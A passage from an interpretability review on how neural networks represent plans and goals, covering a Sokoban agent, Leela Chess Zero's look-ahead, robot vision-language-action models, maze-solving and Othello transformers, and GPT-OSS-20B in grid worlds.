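Each convolution extends a path by only one square, so a long plan takes several steps to form. This helps explain why standing still for six steps at the start raised the share of medium-difficulty levels the network solved from 76.6% to 81.3%. The agent also gains time on its own by walking in circles early in a level. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that making it stand still for six steps removed about 75% of these early circles, which suggests that most of them give the network time to plan.

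### Larger boards and other networks

Because the convolutional layers can run on a board of any size, the researchers could test the mechanism far outside the training conditions. The final dense layer accepts only 10×10 boards (the playing area plus its border of walls), so they replaced it with a small probe that reads the next move from the last ConvLSTM layer.

On a 40×40 level, the original network failed because its path faded after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update the memory, including the plan extension kernels, by a constant, the path reached further and the agent solved the level. The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network at 1.4 stuck in a loop on the same level, so 1.2 is probably correct. In either case, the researchers found the fix by knowing what the weights do, which is good evidence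 for the account of how paths grow.

Taufeeque and colleagues also examined four more DRCs from separate training runs. In each, an automatic method found between 28 and 36 channels that predicted future moves, compared with 38 in the original. All four had short-term and long-term channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions. The researchers compared only the channels and kernels, and did not report repeating the ablations or edits.

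Bush and colleagues found the same square-level labels in a convolutional network with 24 residual blocks and no memory, so the plan doesn't depend on recurrence. The network never shrinks its grid, so each square keeps its own position in every block. Probes for box pushes improved until about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's moves until about the sixteenth. The network may therefore plan the boxes' routes before the agent's.

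The result carried over less well to another game, a simplified Pac-Man. Probes found little sign of a plan for the whole episode. They did better at predicting where the agent would go in the next 16 steps, but for those steps, probes that read a 3×3 patch predicted directions much better than probes that read a single square. So a network need not store each move neatly at its own square, even if its memory is the size of the board.

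### What remains unread

The 21 unlabelled channels are the most obvious gap. The researchers think these channels matter little, and erasing all 37 non-path channels together did only modest damage. But that test erased only what the channels had carried over from the previous step, so they may still contribute within a step.

The encoder, the two convolutional layers that first process the picture, can't be read weight by weight either. It contains no nonlinearity, so its channels have no privileged axes. The researchers instead multiplied the encoder's filters with those of the next layer, which gives a single 9×9 filter from the picture to each gate. These combined filters are readable and show how paths start at boxes and targets.

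The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, and nobody knows what triggers the switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change which plan it follows, for no apparent reason.

### The plan and the goal

Researchers can thus read this agent's planned moves in detail, but its goal is less interesting to read because the game marks it on the board. The entity channels show where the targets are, but they mostly repeat what is already visible there. The current board alone predicts these channels' activations with an average correlation of 0.71, and adding the agent's future moves raises this only to 0.77. For the box-movement channels, the same addition raises the correlation from 0.21 to 0.66.

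Goal selection would be more informative, since the agent has to decide which box goes to which target. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the next target. Its F1 was only 0.54, and edits based on it changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 4.6% of cases on average, or 13.2% by the best-case measure. The network may not represent this choice separately, because a path from a box to a target already pairs the two. Bush and colleagues saw such paths switch targets while a plan was forming.

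Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They argue that the path channels act partly as a value function, an estimate of how good each push would be, in which targets contribute positive values and obstacles contribute negative ones. The comparison is reasonable but incomplete. The agent loses 0.1 points of reward with every step, so a longer path should have a lower value, but the activations don't reflect this penalty.

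The agent usually takes the shorter path anyway, because the kernels finish it sooner. The researchers showed this by writing two unfinished paths into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and one 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the agent took the longer one. When the longer path had three squares left to fill and the shorter had two, it took the shorter one. The preference for short routes is therefore a side effect of how paths grow, and someone who searched the channels would find paths but no representation of their length as something to minimize.

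## Transformers that give each chess square or image patch its own token

The Sokoban agent's plan is easy to read because its memory has the same shape as the board. A transformer can have a similar layout without convolution if its designers give each place its own token. The network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, has one token for each of the 64 squares. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that information about a move two turns ahead is often in the token for the square where the piece will land (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024).

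Leela normally combines its network with a search through possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues studied only the policy network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that picks a move in a single pass, without search. A bot that plays this way with a slightly smaller network has reached ratings over 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

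### Why a move stays on its squares

Each token starts with the piece on its square, if there is one, and a list of the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move. After the last layer, the network computes two vectors for every square, one for moves that start there and one for moves that end there. The score of a move from square a to square b is the dot product

score(a → b) = source(a) · target(b)

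Suppose each vector has only two numbers. A knight's square has the source vector (2, 1), and the two squares the knight can reach have the target vectors (3, 0) and (1, 2). The two moves score 6 and 4. If no other move is legal, a softmax gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%.

A move's score depends only on the final vectors of its two squares, so anything the network computes about the move must reach one of those squares by the last layer to affect the score. Early layers can put this information there, and the residual stream carries it forward. The MLPs use the same weights on every square, so a direction that represents "a rook should land here" can have the same meaning across the board, much like a channel in a convolutional network.

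Lin, Jin and colleagues measured how strongly a newer Leela network concentrates information in this way in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). They used relatives of the sparse autoencoder to split the network's computations into features. Across 1,000 random positions, features on the top move's starting and landing squares accounted for a larger share of the features' total influence on that move in deeper layers, and the share was close to 100% by layer 14. One feature in that layer, when active, was on the top move's landing square 99.2% of the time.

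*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the one-token-per-square layout with that of Allie, a network with one token for each move played so far. It cites evidence that networks like Allie reconstruct the whole board at every token, so a single vector has to describe all 64 squares. Having one token per square also lets a researcher see where on the board a feature is active. Some features in the paper's own network were hard to interpret from whole positions but became clear once the researchers looked at the active squares.

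The output never scores *future* moves, so the layout only indirectly explains why information about them would stay on their squares. One plausible reason is that the network uses the same weights in every position. A rook move that is two turns away now may be the move to play later, and its score will then depend on the squares where it starts and ends. A network that has learned to assess the move on those squares could reuse the same computation ahead of time. Jenner and colleagues tested a similar guess.

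### The move after next

In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn separately, so the rook move is the third move. They made a second version of the position by changing what was on h6 so that the knight move no longer worked, then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time.

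In an early layer, the copy had the largest effect at h6, where the two inputs differed. In a middle layer, it had the largest effect at h4, where the rook would land two turns later, and in a late layer, at g6, where the knight would land immediately.

The same sequence appeared on average across 22,500 puzzles. The researchers measured each effect as a drop in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they also patched the most important square in each puzzle apart from the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. This lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

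The information on h4 has to get to g6 to affect the choice of the first move. An attention head in layer 12, L12H12, often carries it there. The head has a table of 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight was the one that moves information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and had a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together.

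Other heads seem to compute what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. This suggests that the network computes what the piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

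The researchers also trained a probe to name the third move's landing square. The probe takes the landing square of the first move as given and scores every square y by

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(first)) + c

where h(y) is the residual stream vector at y, h(first) is the vector at the first move's landing square, and U, V and c are learned. This is how an attention head compares two tokens, apart from the added constant. After layer 12, the probe was right in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for probes on an untrained copy of the network.

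The probe multiplies activations from two squares, so it isn't strictly linear. But for a given position, each square's score is a weighted sum of its activations, with weights that depend on the first landing square. The third move is therefore harder to read than the Sokoban agent's next push, but much easier to read than something that requires an arbitrary nonlinear probe.

### How the researchers chose the puzzles

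Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept 2.5%. They wanted positions that were too hard for simple rules of thumb, so they used a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters as a filter. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10%. Leela had to give each of those moves at least 50%, since they had no reason to expect a network to represent a correct line that it fails to find. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because otherwise the third move might depend on an unpredictable reply.

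The 92% figure therefore applies to difficult, forcing positions that Leela solves. In a quiet position, several continuations may be equally good, and the network may not look ahead at all.

The filter also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there. Most of the effects were weaker in the other 17%, where zeroing the important entry of L12H12 had less effect than zeroing all the other entries.

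In these puzzles, the best third move is always the one Leela would go on to play. A square could therefore stand out because a rook would be strong there, whether or not the network is planning to move one there. Researchers need positions with more than one good line to distinguish a strong move from a planned one.

### Longer lines and competing lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied such positions in the same network, using 609 puzzles with two good continuations to which Leela gave roughly equal probabilities. Patching the landing square of the third move in one continuation often made the network more likely to start the other, as one would expect if the network looks ahead. The result also means that the network can represent two incompatible plans on the board at once, so a future move found on a square may not be the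 one the network will choose.

Cruz also found that patching the landing square of the fifth move affected the first move in most types of puzzle. Probes identified the seventh move more often than in an untrained network, but with low accuracy, so seven moves may be close to the limit of the network's lookahead.

The results depended heavily on the pattern of landing squares. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's landing square and the third move went elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 also mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in lines that didn't.

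The opponent's moves only partly fit the map. Probes could find them, but patching their landing squares had little effect unless one of the player's own moves landed there too. Cruz suggests the network may use this information indirectly, in a way patching misses. He also says he can't tell from his results whether the network is planning or has learned very sophisticated patterns.

### When the network finds the right move and plays another

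Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used the one-token-per-square layout to see which move Leela would play if it stopped early. They applied the network's output stage to the vectors on all 64 squares after each layer. They use the term *forgotten puzzles* for puzzles in which the correct move ranked first after a middle layer but not after the last. Using filters based on those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

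Look-ahead still seemed to work in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square was again unusually important in the middle layers, and probes predicted it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. In one example, the correct move's final probability was only 5.8%, but even that depended on look-ahead, since zeroing the single entry in L12H12 reduced it to 1.0%.

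The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues compared the moves each layer favoured using an older chess program's measures, such as king safety and threats. The late layers increasingly favoured safety. Steering layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

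This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the problem, but the steering did more than restore lost answers. On a general set of puzzles, the steered network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, and it failed some that it had solved without steering. Part of the improvement may come from bolder play, which tends to suit puzzles.

The training objective didn't favor the safe moves. Leela's policy network learns to match the results of a search. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. They think such positions were probably absent from training, and that the network's caution, which usually helps, carried over to positions where it doesn't. The maze network's pull toward the corner may work in a similar way, since it can send the mouse away from cheese that the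 network has located. In both networks, someone could read a target or a plan correctly and still predict the wrong move.

### A plan to mate and the aim of winning

These experiments read intended or candidate moves but not the aim of winning, and it is hard to see how the same methods could read that aim. Researchers can train a probe for a future move by comparing positions where the rook goes to h4 with positions where it goes elsewhere. But Leela learned from games in which both sides were trying to win, so there is no matching set of positions in which it was trying to lose.

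The closest thing to a goal representation that the researchers found is an estimate of who is winning. Lin and colleagues describe a feature that tends to be active on every square when the network predicts a very good result. This estimate applies to the whole position, so it doesn't belong to any particular square. It also describes how the game is going, and an observer with no interest in winning could judge that just as well.

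Leela predicts the game's result as well as choosing moves, but its moves don't always follow from that prediction. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it predicted a better result after the correct move than after the move it preferred. The comparison somewhat favors the predictions over the move choices, because the network makes the predictions in separate passes that start one move later.

In an earlier study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed the convolutional program on which Leela is based. They searched for a broad range of human chess concepts and showed when in training, and where in the network, they were represented. The researchers still needed probes despite the convolutional architecture, because a concept such as king safety depends on many squares at once. They didn't test for look-ahead, so the study can't show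 whether a future move is easier to read in a convolutional network than in a transformer. Repeating the patching experiments on one of Leela's convolutional versions would be a fairer comparison.

### Robots that see in patches

*Vision-language-action models* control robots using camera images and a written instruction. The transformer receives tokens for image patches, followed by tokens for the text. A second network, the *action expert*, reads the transformer's activations and generates the arm's movements. In *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026) looked for the target's location in three of these models: π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot.

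In one example, an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. The researchers copied activations from a run with a different input and checked where the arm went. The table shows where the arm should go, depending on what the copied activations carry.

| Copied activations carry | Objects swapped, banana requested | Same scene, banana requested | Objects swapped, apple requested |
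|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the scene | Right | Left | Right |
| Target identity | Right | Right | Left |
| Target location | Left | Right | Right |

No two rows are the same, so the three tests together can separate the target's identity from its location. In the early layers, the image tokens carried the layout, and the noun in the instruction carried the target's identity. In later layers, the text tokens carried the target's location. At layer 18 of MolmoAct2, patching four tokens (the object's name, the full stop after the instruction, and two occurrences of "the") had 89% of the effect of patching all the text.

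Giving each image patch its own token was therefore not enough to keep the target location in the image tokens. A likely reason is that the action expert can read from any token, whereas Leela's output has to read each move from the tokens of its two squares. Token order also matters. In MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, the image tokens come before the instruction and can't attend to it, so they can't mark which object is the target. In π0.5, the image tokens can attend to the instruction, and they also carried the target location in the middle layers.

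The action expert got most of this information from a band of one to three layers. When the researchers trained a version of MolmoBot whose action expert could read only three of the 36 layers, it succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated trials, compared with 46.9% for the original.

The patching experiments covered only 13 pairs of objects, two positions and the first moment of each task. They show that some activations can redirect the arm, but Swann and colleagues did not decode those activations into coordinates, so the text tokens might hold either a position on the table or a plan for a particular movement.

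Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, made larger edits. They recorded a robot model's activations during one task and inserted them during another. With π0.5, the robot followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, although its cameras showed a different scene. The rate was lower for two other models, SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0%). In a test on a physical arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm after making the recording. The arm still reached for the old position in all 50 trials, and closed on empty air if no other block was there.

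The inserted activations therefore specified a fixed place or path and did not adjust to the object's current position. But in the π0.5 experiment, Grant and colleagues overwrote late layers of the action expert at every time step, which is close to replaying the movement. Their result is better evidence about how the model encodes a movement than about how it represents the target object.

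## Transformers that read a maze as text

Leela's network has one token for each square, so researchers can lay its activations out on a board. Researchers have also trained transformers on mazes like the convolutional maze agent's, but written as text, where a token's position doesn't correspond to a place in the maze. Using trained tools, they recovered the maze's whole layout from the activations and changed the model's route by editing that internal layout. They did not recover the target this way.

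### A maze as a shuffled list

This invented 2×2 maze shows the format. Each cell is a pair of numbers, row first and then column.

```
connections:   (1,1) – (1,0) ;   (0,0) – (0,1) ;   (1,1) – (0,1) ;
origin:        (0,0)
target:        (1,0)
path:          (0,0)  (0,1)  (1,1)  (1,0)
```

Each cell, dash and semicolon is one token, and other tokens mark where each part starts and ends. The target is directly below the origin, but the list has no connection between them, so the path must go through other cells. The model receives everything except the path, which it then writes one token at a time.

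The software behind this format, described in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (2023), shuffles the connections by default. Here, cell (0,0) is the fifth token in the list, but if its connection came last, it would be the ninth, and the maze would be the same. Cell (1,1) appears in two separate places. Arghal and colleagues wrote out grids row by row for their language model, so the square below is always a fixed number of tokens later, whereas the shuffled list has no such rule.

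The cell names don't help at first either, because the model treats "(0,0)" as a single vocabulary item and starts training with no information that it is next to "(0,1)". *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) found that training gave nearby cells similar vectors. A model could learn this from the list, because connected cells always appear together, whatever the order of the connections.

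### The whole maze in one vector

Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream at a single token, the marker that opens the path. For each cell and each of the four directions, a probe predicted whether there was a wall. The marker is the same in every maze, so its vector can contain information about the walls only if attention has brought that information in from other tokens.

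In the best models, the probes were over 90% accurate, usually after one of the first few layers. Some of that accuracy could come from guessing, because some walls are easy to predict. A 6×6 maze needs 144 probes, 24 of them for outer walls that are always there. If the maze has no loops, 70 of the other 120 sides are open. Always answering "wall" at the edge and "open" inside would be right 65% of the time. The best probes clearly beat that baseline, and a researcher could use them to draw nearly the whole maze from one vector.

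The probes became more accurate at about the same point in training as the model got better at solving mazes. Ivanitskiy and colleagues called this "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the model uses the map. A smaller model, trained only on mazes without forks, never developed a clear linear map, though it could often follow corridors.

The map also proved hard to edit. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) tried sparse autoencoders in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* because, they report, it had been difficult in earlier work to change the models' behaviour using the directions that linear probes had found.

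### Connections gathered at the semicolons

Spies and colleagues studied two six-layer transformers, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. They differ mainly in how they encode token position, though Stan also has eight attention heads per layer to Terry's four.

Stan uses *learned position embeddings*. It adds a vector p for the token's position to the vector e for the token itself, so the first layer receives e + p. As *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) points out, this mixes content and position before the first layer. Terry uses *rotary position encoding*, which adds nothing to the residual stream. It instead rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. If R with a subscript stands for the rotation at that position, the score between a query q at position m and a key k at position n is

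(Rₘ q) · (Rₙ k) = q · (Rₙ₋ₘ k)

Only the distance between the tokens matters. With a rotation of 10 degrees per position, tokens 8 and 5 turn by 80 and 50 degrees, and tokens 20 and 17 by 200 and 170. The difference is 30 degrees both times. (Real encodings use many rates of rotation at once.)

In both models, attention heads in the first layer copy each connection to the semicolon after it by attending to its two cells, which are one and three tokens before the semicolon. Three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's do this. If the maze is coloured like a chessboard, one of Stan's three heads mostly reads the "black" cells and the other two mostly read the "white" ones. Neighbouring cells always have opposite colours, so together these heads cover both ends of every connection, in either order. After about 100 tokens, however, Stan's heads attend five and seven tokens back, so a semicolon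 there receives the previous connection instead of its own.

The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after the first layer and looked for features that predicted whether a semicolon followed a particular connection. Terry needed only one feature per connection, while Stan needed two, one specific to the connection and a general semicolon feature shared by all connections. A second autoencoder trained on Stan gave the same result. The researchers speculate that Stan needs the general feature because it doesn't fully separate a token's position from the map.

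These features changed the models' routes. In one example, the researchers switched on Terry's feature for a connection between (1,2) and (1,3) that the maze did not contain. Terry then wrote a path that went through the wall between those cells.

### Why a probe's direction can fail as an edit

According to Spies and colleagues, edits based on linear probes failed in models with learned positions because a probe's single direction mixes the two features. Suppose that at a semicolon that stores a given connection, the general semicolon feature has strength 2 and the specific feature has strength 3, and that both are 0 where nothing is stored. A probe trained to tell these cases apart could learn the direction (2, 3), since both features help distinguish them. To add the connection at a semicolon that already stores another one, a researcher would add (2, 3) to (2, 0) and get (4, 3). The specific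 feature is now right, but the general one is twice its normal strength, and later layers may never have received such an input. Adding (0, 3) would have avoided this. Terry has only one feature to change, so the problem doesn't arise.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers don't report a direct test of it. The earlier probes also read the marker before the path, whereas these features are at the semicolons. If later layers take the connections directly from the semicolons, editing the marker would leave the original connections in place.

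Simple edits can work in a transformer with learned positions. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied one trained on random routes through Manhattan. They changed the taxi's location in the model's internal representation by subtracting one vector and adding another. When each vector was the average of the activations at an intersection, the edit produced the right next move in 93% of 200 tests. With vectors taken from linear probes, it worked in at most 59%. A probe's direction can therefore be a poor choice for editing even where another single direction works well.

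### Why switching on works better than switching off

Spies and colleagues switched features on by setting them to a high value and off by setting them to zero. Switching features on worked better. They suggest that the models rely more on signs that a connection exists than on the absence of such signs.

However, switching a feature on was a stronger edit than switching one off. A missing connection has no semicolon, so the researchers switched its feature on at every semicolon in the list. An existing connection's feature is normally active only at its own semicolon, so switching it off removed just one copy. The connection's two cells also remained in the input, where later layers could still read them. These differences might explain much of the asymmetry, even if the model does not rely especially on positive signs.

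For Stan, the comparison is weak evidence about the map. Removing a connection from a loop-free maze cuts it in two, so switching one off requires a maze with an extra connection. This made the input longer than any in Stan's training data. Learned position vectors are unreliable beyond the trained length, and Stan failed on these mazes even before any edits. But switching on an extra connection in Stan's activations worked in 35% of cases, even though Stan failed when the text listed the extra connection.

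The convolutional maze agent showed the opposite asymmetry. However, adding its cheese vector only strengthened an existing signal, whereas switching on a connection supplies a missing one.

### When a position signal makes reading easier

In image models, learned positions can make a map easier to read, though they may have made Stan's harder to read. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) compared four vision transformers with learned positions and four with rotary encoding. In each model with learned positions, about 20 of a sparse autoencoder's 3,840 features were active in particular rows or columns of the image, and together they formed a coordinate system. In one model, a linear probe identified a patch's exact position 99.7% of the time, but only 22.9% of the time after the researchers set these features to zero. Removing the same number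 of random features left accuracy at 99.1%.

The models also used these features. Shuffling them between patches, without changing the image, lowered classification accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points.

The rotary models had no such features. Linear probes could still read rows and columns from the image models' vectors, however. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) therefore goes too far, at least for the image models, when it describes relative encodings, including rotary ones, as leaving no persistent trace of position in a transformer's vectors. Attention builds up positional information over the first few layers and can partly rebuild it later. When Mannes and colleagues switched off all rotations in the first six layers and restored them afterwards, 50% to 71% of the spatial structure had returned by the last layer.

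Position was also much easier to read near the border. After four layers, probes identified the row or column of border patches with 95% to 100% accuracy, compared with 14% to 56% for interior patches. Rotations give only the distance between patches, so a model must use a landmark, such as the image's edge, to compute absolute position.

The contrast with the mazes probably arises because position means something different in the two inputs. A token's position in an image corresponds to a location in the picture, so adding it to the token's vector gives a probe spatial information to read. When a maze's connections are listed in shuffled order, a token's position is unrelated to the layout, but it is still mixed into the same vector as the connections. The maze evidence is thin because there is only one model of each kind, and the difference in attention heads may also matter.

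### A board recovered from moves

Othello-GPT, the transformer trained on lists of Othello moves, was an earlier case of a map recovered from text. *Emergent World Representations* describes a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Like the maze-cell tokens, these don't show which squares are neighbours. After training on 20 million random legal games, the model's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorized games can't explain this, because the error rate on complete games rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed one of the four possible opening moves from training.

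Linear probes decoded the board well only after researchers relabelled the discs from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours". The table shows why the labels matter.

| Player to move | Disc belongs to | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Me | Black |
| Black | You | White |
| White | Me | White |
| White | You | Black |

If the network stores "mine or yours" and "whose turn it is" as two separate numbers, a disc's colour depends on their combination, which a linear probe can't read. The relative labels are more useful to the network because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains, judging whether a move is legal requires knowing only which discs belong to the player moving. With these labels, the same rule works for both players.

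Here, a token's position in the text does carry useful information, since odd moves usually belong to Black and even moves to White. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* reports attention heads that read only the current player's moves or only the opponent's. The researchers also edited the activations to flip a disc, then checked the model's predictions against the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 2.72 errors without an edit. Adding a vector from the linear probe reduced this to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 from a more complicated edit based on a nonlinear probe.

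Even so, the board doesn't explain everything the model does. Late in the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. The model may use shortcuts once most squares are full, although editing the board still changed its predictions at that stage.

Researchers may need to search for the right labels in other transformers too. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* describes a network trained on Sudoku that organizes the puzzle by rows, columns and boxes instead of by individual cells. A researcher who probed only for the contents of each cell could miss much of what the network represents.

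### The map without the target

Neither maze study isolates a representation of the target cell. The probes in the earlier study predict walls, and the features that Spies and colleagues edited represent connections. When an edit changed the route, it changed the model's representation of the maze but left the target the same. Othello-GPT can't provide the missing evidence of a goal representation, because it learned from random legal moves and its training didn't reward winning.

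The maze studies come closest to finding a goal representation with an attention head that attends to the marker after the target. Ivanitskiy and colleagues suggest that a later head might then attend one token further back, to the target cell, but they did not test this.

The models' mistakes suggest that they represent the target and the map at least partly separately. On 6×6 mazes, the larger model in the earlier study reached the target 99.2% of the time, but only 84.0% of its paths respected the walls. For the smaller model, the figures were 94.5% and 37.5%. A model with a poor map can still end its path on the target, perhaps by copying the target from the prompt.

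The Manhattan model shows that researchers can isolate goal information in a transformer without a spatial layout. Its prompt gives an origin and a destination, followed by the turns a taxi has taken so far, such as north or south-west. Beckmann and colleagues grouped activations by the direction from the taxi to its destination, averaged each group, and combined the averages into two axes. An activation's coordinates on these axes give an estimate of the direction to the destination, with a median error of 18 degrees.

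Removing this *goal compass* left at least 99.5% of moves legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. Removing two random axes instead had no effect. Setting the compass to a chosen direction also made the taxi travel roughly that way. The compass is therefore a goal representation, and it is linear because each reading is a weighted sum. It encodes the target's direction relative to the taxi, which changes as the taxi moves, rather than a fixed location on the map.

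Researchers could look for the target in the maze models by writing two prompts that differ only in the target token, with the same origin and the same connections in the same order. Copying activations from one run to the other, layer by layer, would show where the information about the target goes.

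## A language model agent walking through a grid

The transformers in the text-maze studies were small and trained only on mazes. Arghal and colleagues gave a similar task to GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI with downloadable weights. They could recover the goal's approximate location from the model's activations, but a linear probe did much worse than a nonlinear one. This difference is weak evidence that the model stores its goal in an opaque form, partly because of how the linear probe worked and partly because neither probe read the tokens of the grid itself.

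### The grid and the useless key

The model receives a text drawing of the whole grid, with numbered rows and columns. In this invented example, A marks the agent and G marks the goal.

```
  0 1 2 3 4
0 # # # # #
1 # _ _ G #
2 # A # _ #
3 # _ _ _ #
4 # # # # #
```

The real grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15, and the researchers made sure each cell was exactly one token. At every step, the model wrote some reasoning, then named one move.

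On 7×7 grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were on a shortest path to the goal, compared with 78.7% on 15×15 grids. It made no wrong moves in empty grids, but a third of its moves were wrong in mazes without loops. Rotating or mirroring the grids made no significant difference.

The researchers also tested whether other objects attract the model. When a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first, it reached the goal in every run. They then removed the door but left the now useless key, and the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were suboptimal, but 75% of those went towards the key.

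Some of those moves would have gone that way by chance, and the prompt may have contributed by explaining that keys open doors. In another test, the model could choose between two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it, and it collected the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71.4% compared with 75.5%), but that gap could easily be due to chance.

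The key, like the right-hand end of a CoinRun level, usually goes together with success, so an agent may pursue it for that reason. Finding out whether the model treats the key as a target would require reading its goal selection. The probes in this study can't do that because they have no label for keys.

### A map from three tokens

Arghal and colleagues read the residual stream at the last three tokens before the model starts to reason. These tokens belong to the *chat template*, the fixed text that separates the user's message from the model's reply. They are a marker that ends the message, a marker that opens the next one, and the word "assistant". Like the marker before the path in the text mazes, they are the same in every prompt, so information about the grid reaches them only through attention.

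The probe receives these activations and the coordinates of one cell, and predicts whether the cell is a wall, open floor, the agent or the goal. (A fifth label, padding, lets one probe handle all grid sizes.) Running the probe on every cell produces a map. At layer 15, on 11×11 grids, a nonlinear probe labelled 75.7% of cells correctly, and a linear probe 39.1%. At layer 7, the nonlinear probe could already find the goal but placed it less precisely, and by layer 23 the map was getting worse again.

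The nonlinear probe's recall for the goal cell was 83% to 99%, depending on grid size. Its precision was low because it usually labelled neighbouring cells as the goal too. A probe that marks five cells as the goal and gets one right has 100% recall but 20% precision. The training method may have encouraged this, because an example command in the code that Arghal and colleagues published balances the labels within each run. For a probe trained that way, the "goal" label is far more common in its training data than on a real grid.

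The cell with the highest probability of being the goal was on average less than two squares from the true goal, even on 15×15 grids. Two cells picked at random inside such a grid are on average between eight and nine squares apart. So the three tokens carry the goal's approximate location, but much less information about individual walls.

### Why the linear probe was bound to fail

The linear probe's low score would be good evidence of nonlinear storage if the probe could have drawn a correct map from linearly stored information. It could not. For each label, it computes

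score(label) = w · h + a x + b y + c

where h is the activation vector, x and y are the cell's coordinates, and w, a, b and c are learned weights that differ between labels. The activations and the coordinates are added separately, so the probe has no way to check whether they match.

Suppose a corridor has five cells, and one activation gives the number of the goal's cell. This representation is simple, but a linear probe that scores each cell using the activation and the cell's number can't reliably identify the goal. The probe should score cell 1 above cell 5 when the activation is 1, and cell 5 above cell 1 when the activation is 5. But moving from cell 1 to cell 5 changes the score by the same amount whatever the activation, so the probe gets at least one of these cases wrong. A nonlinear probe can learn to check whether the two numbers are equal.

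Even with five labels, the linear probe can only divide the cells of any one grid into blocks with straight edges, one block per label. Walls surround each grid, and a probe that labelled the whole border "wall" would also have to label everything inside it "wall".

A fairer linear test would train separate weights for every cell, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues did for the walls of their text mazes. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this with the same language model on 5×5 grids in *Represented but Not Used*. Their agent sees only the cells next to it, and the prompt lists the coordinates of all the free cells and obstacles it has found so far. Linear probes at the final prompt token correctly labelled 96.3% of cells as free, blocked or not yet seen, and got the entire map right in 72.2% of cases. Giving each cell its most common label would be right about 61% of the time and would never get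 the entire map right.

This test was easier because the grid had fewer cells and the prompt stated coordinates explicitly. It shows that GPT-OSS-20B can represent a map linearly at the end of its prompt, but not that it does so for the larger drawn grids.

Luo and colleagues used a linear probe to predict the number of steps to the goal from every cell. The probe did this well even where a known obstacle forced a detour, and it is too simple to have worked out the detours itself. They did not probe for the goal cell directly, but the distances also identify it, because it is the cell at distance zero.

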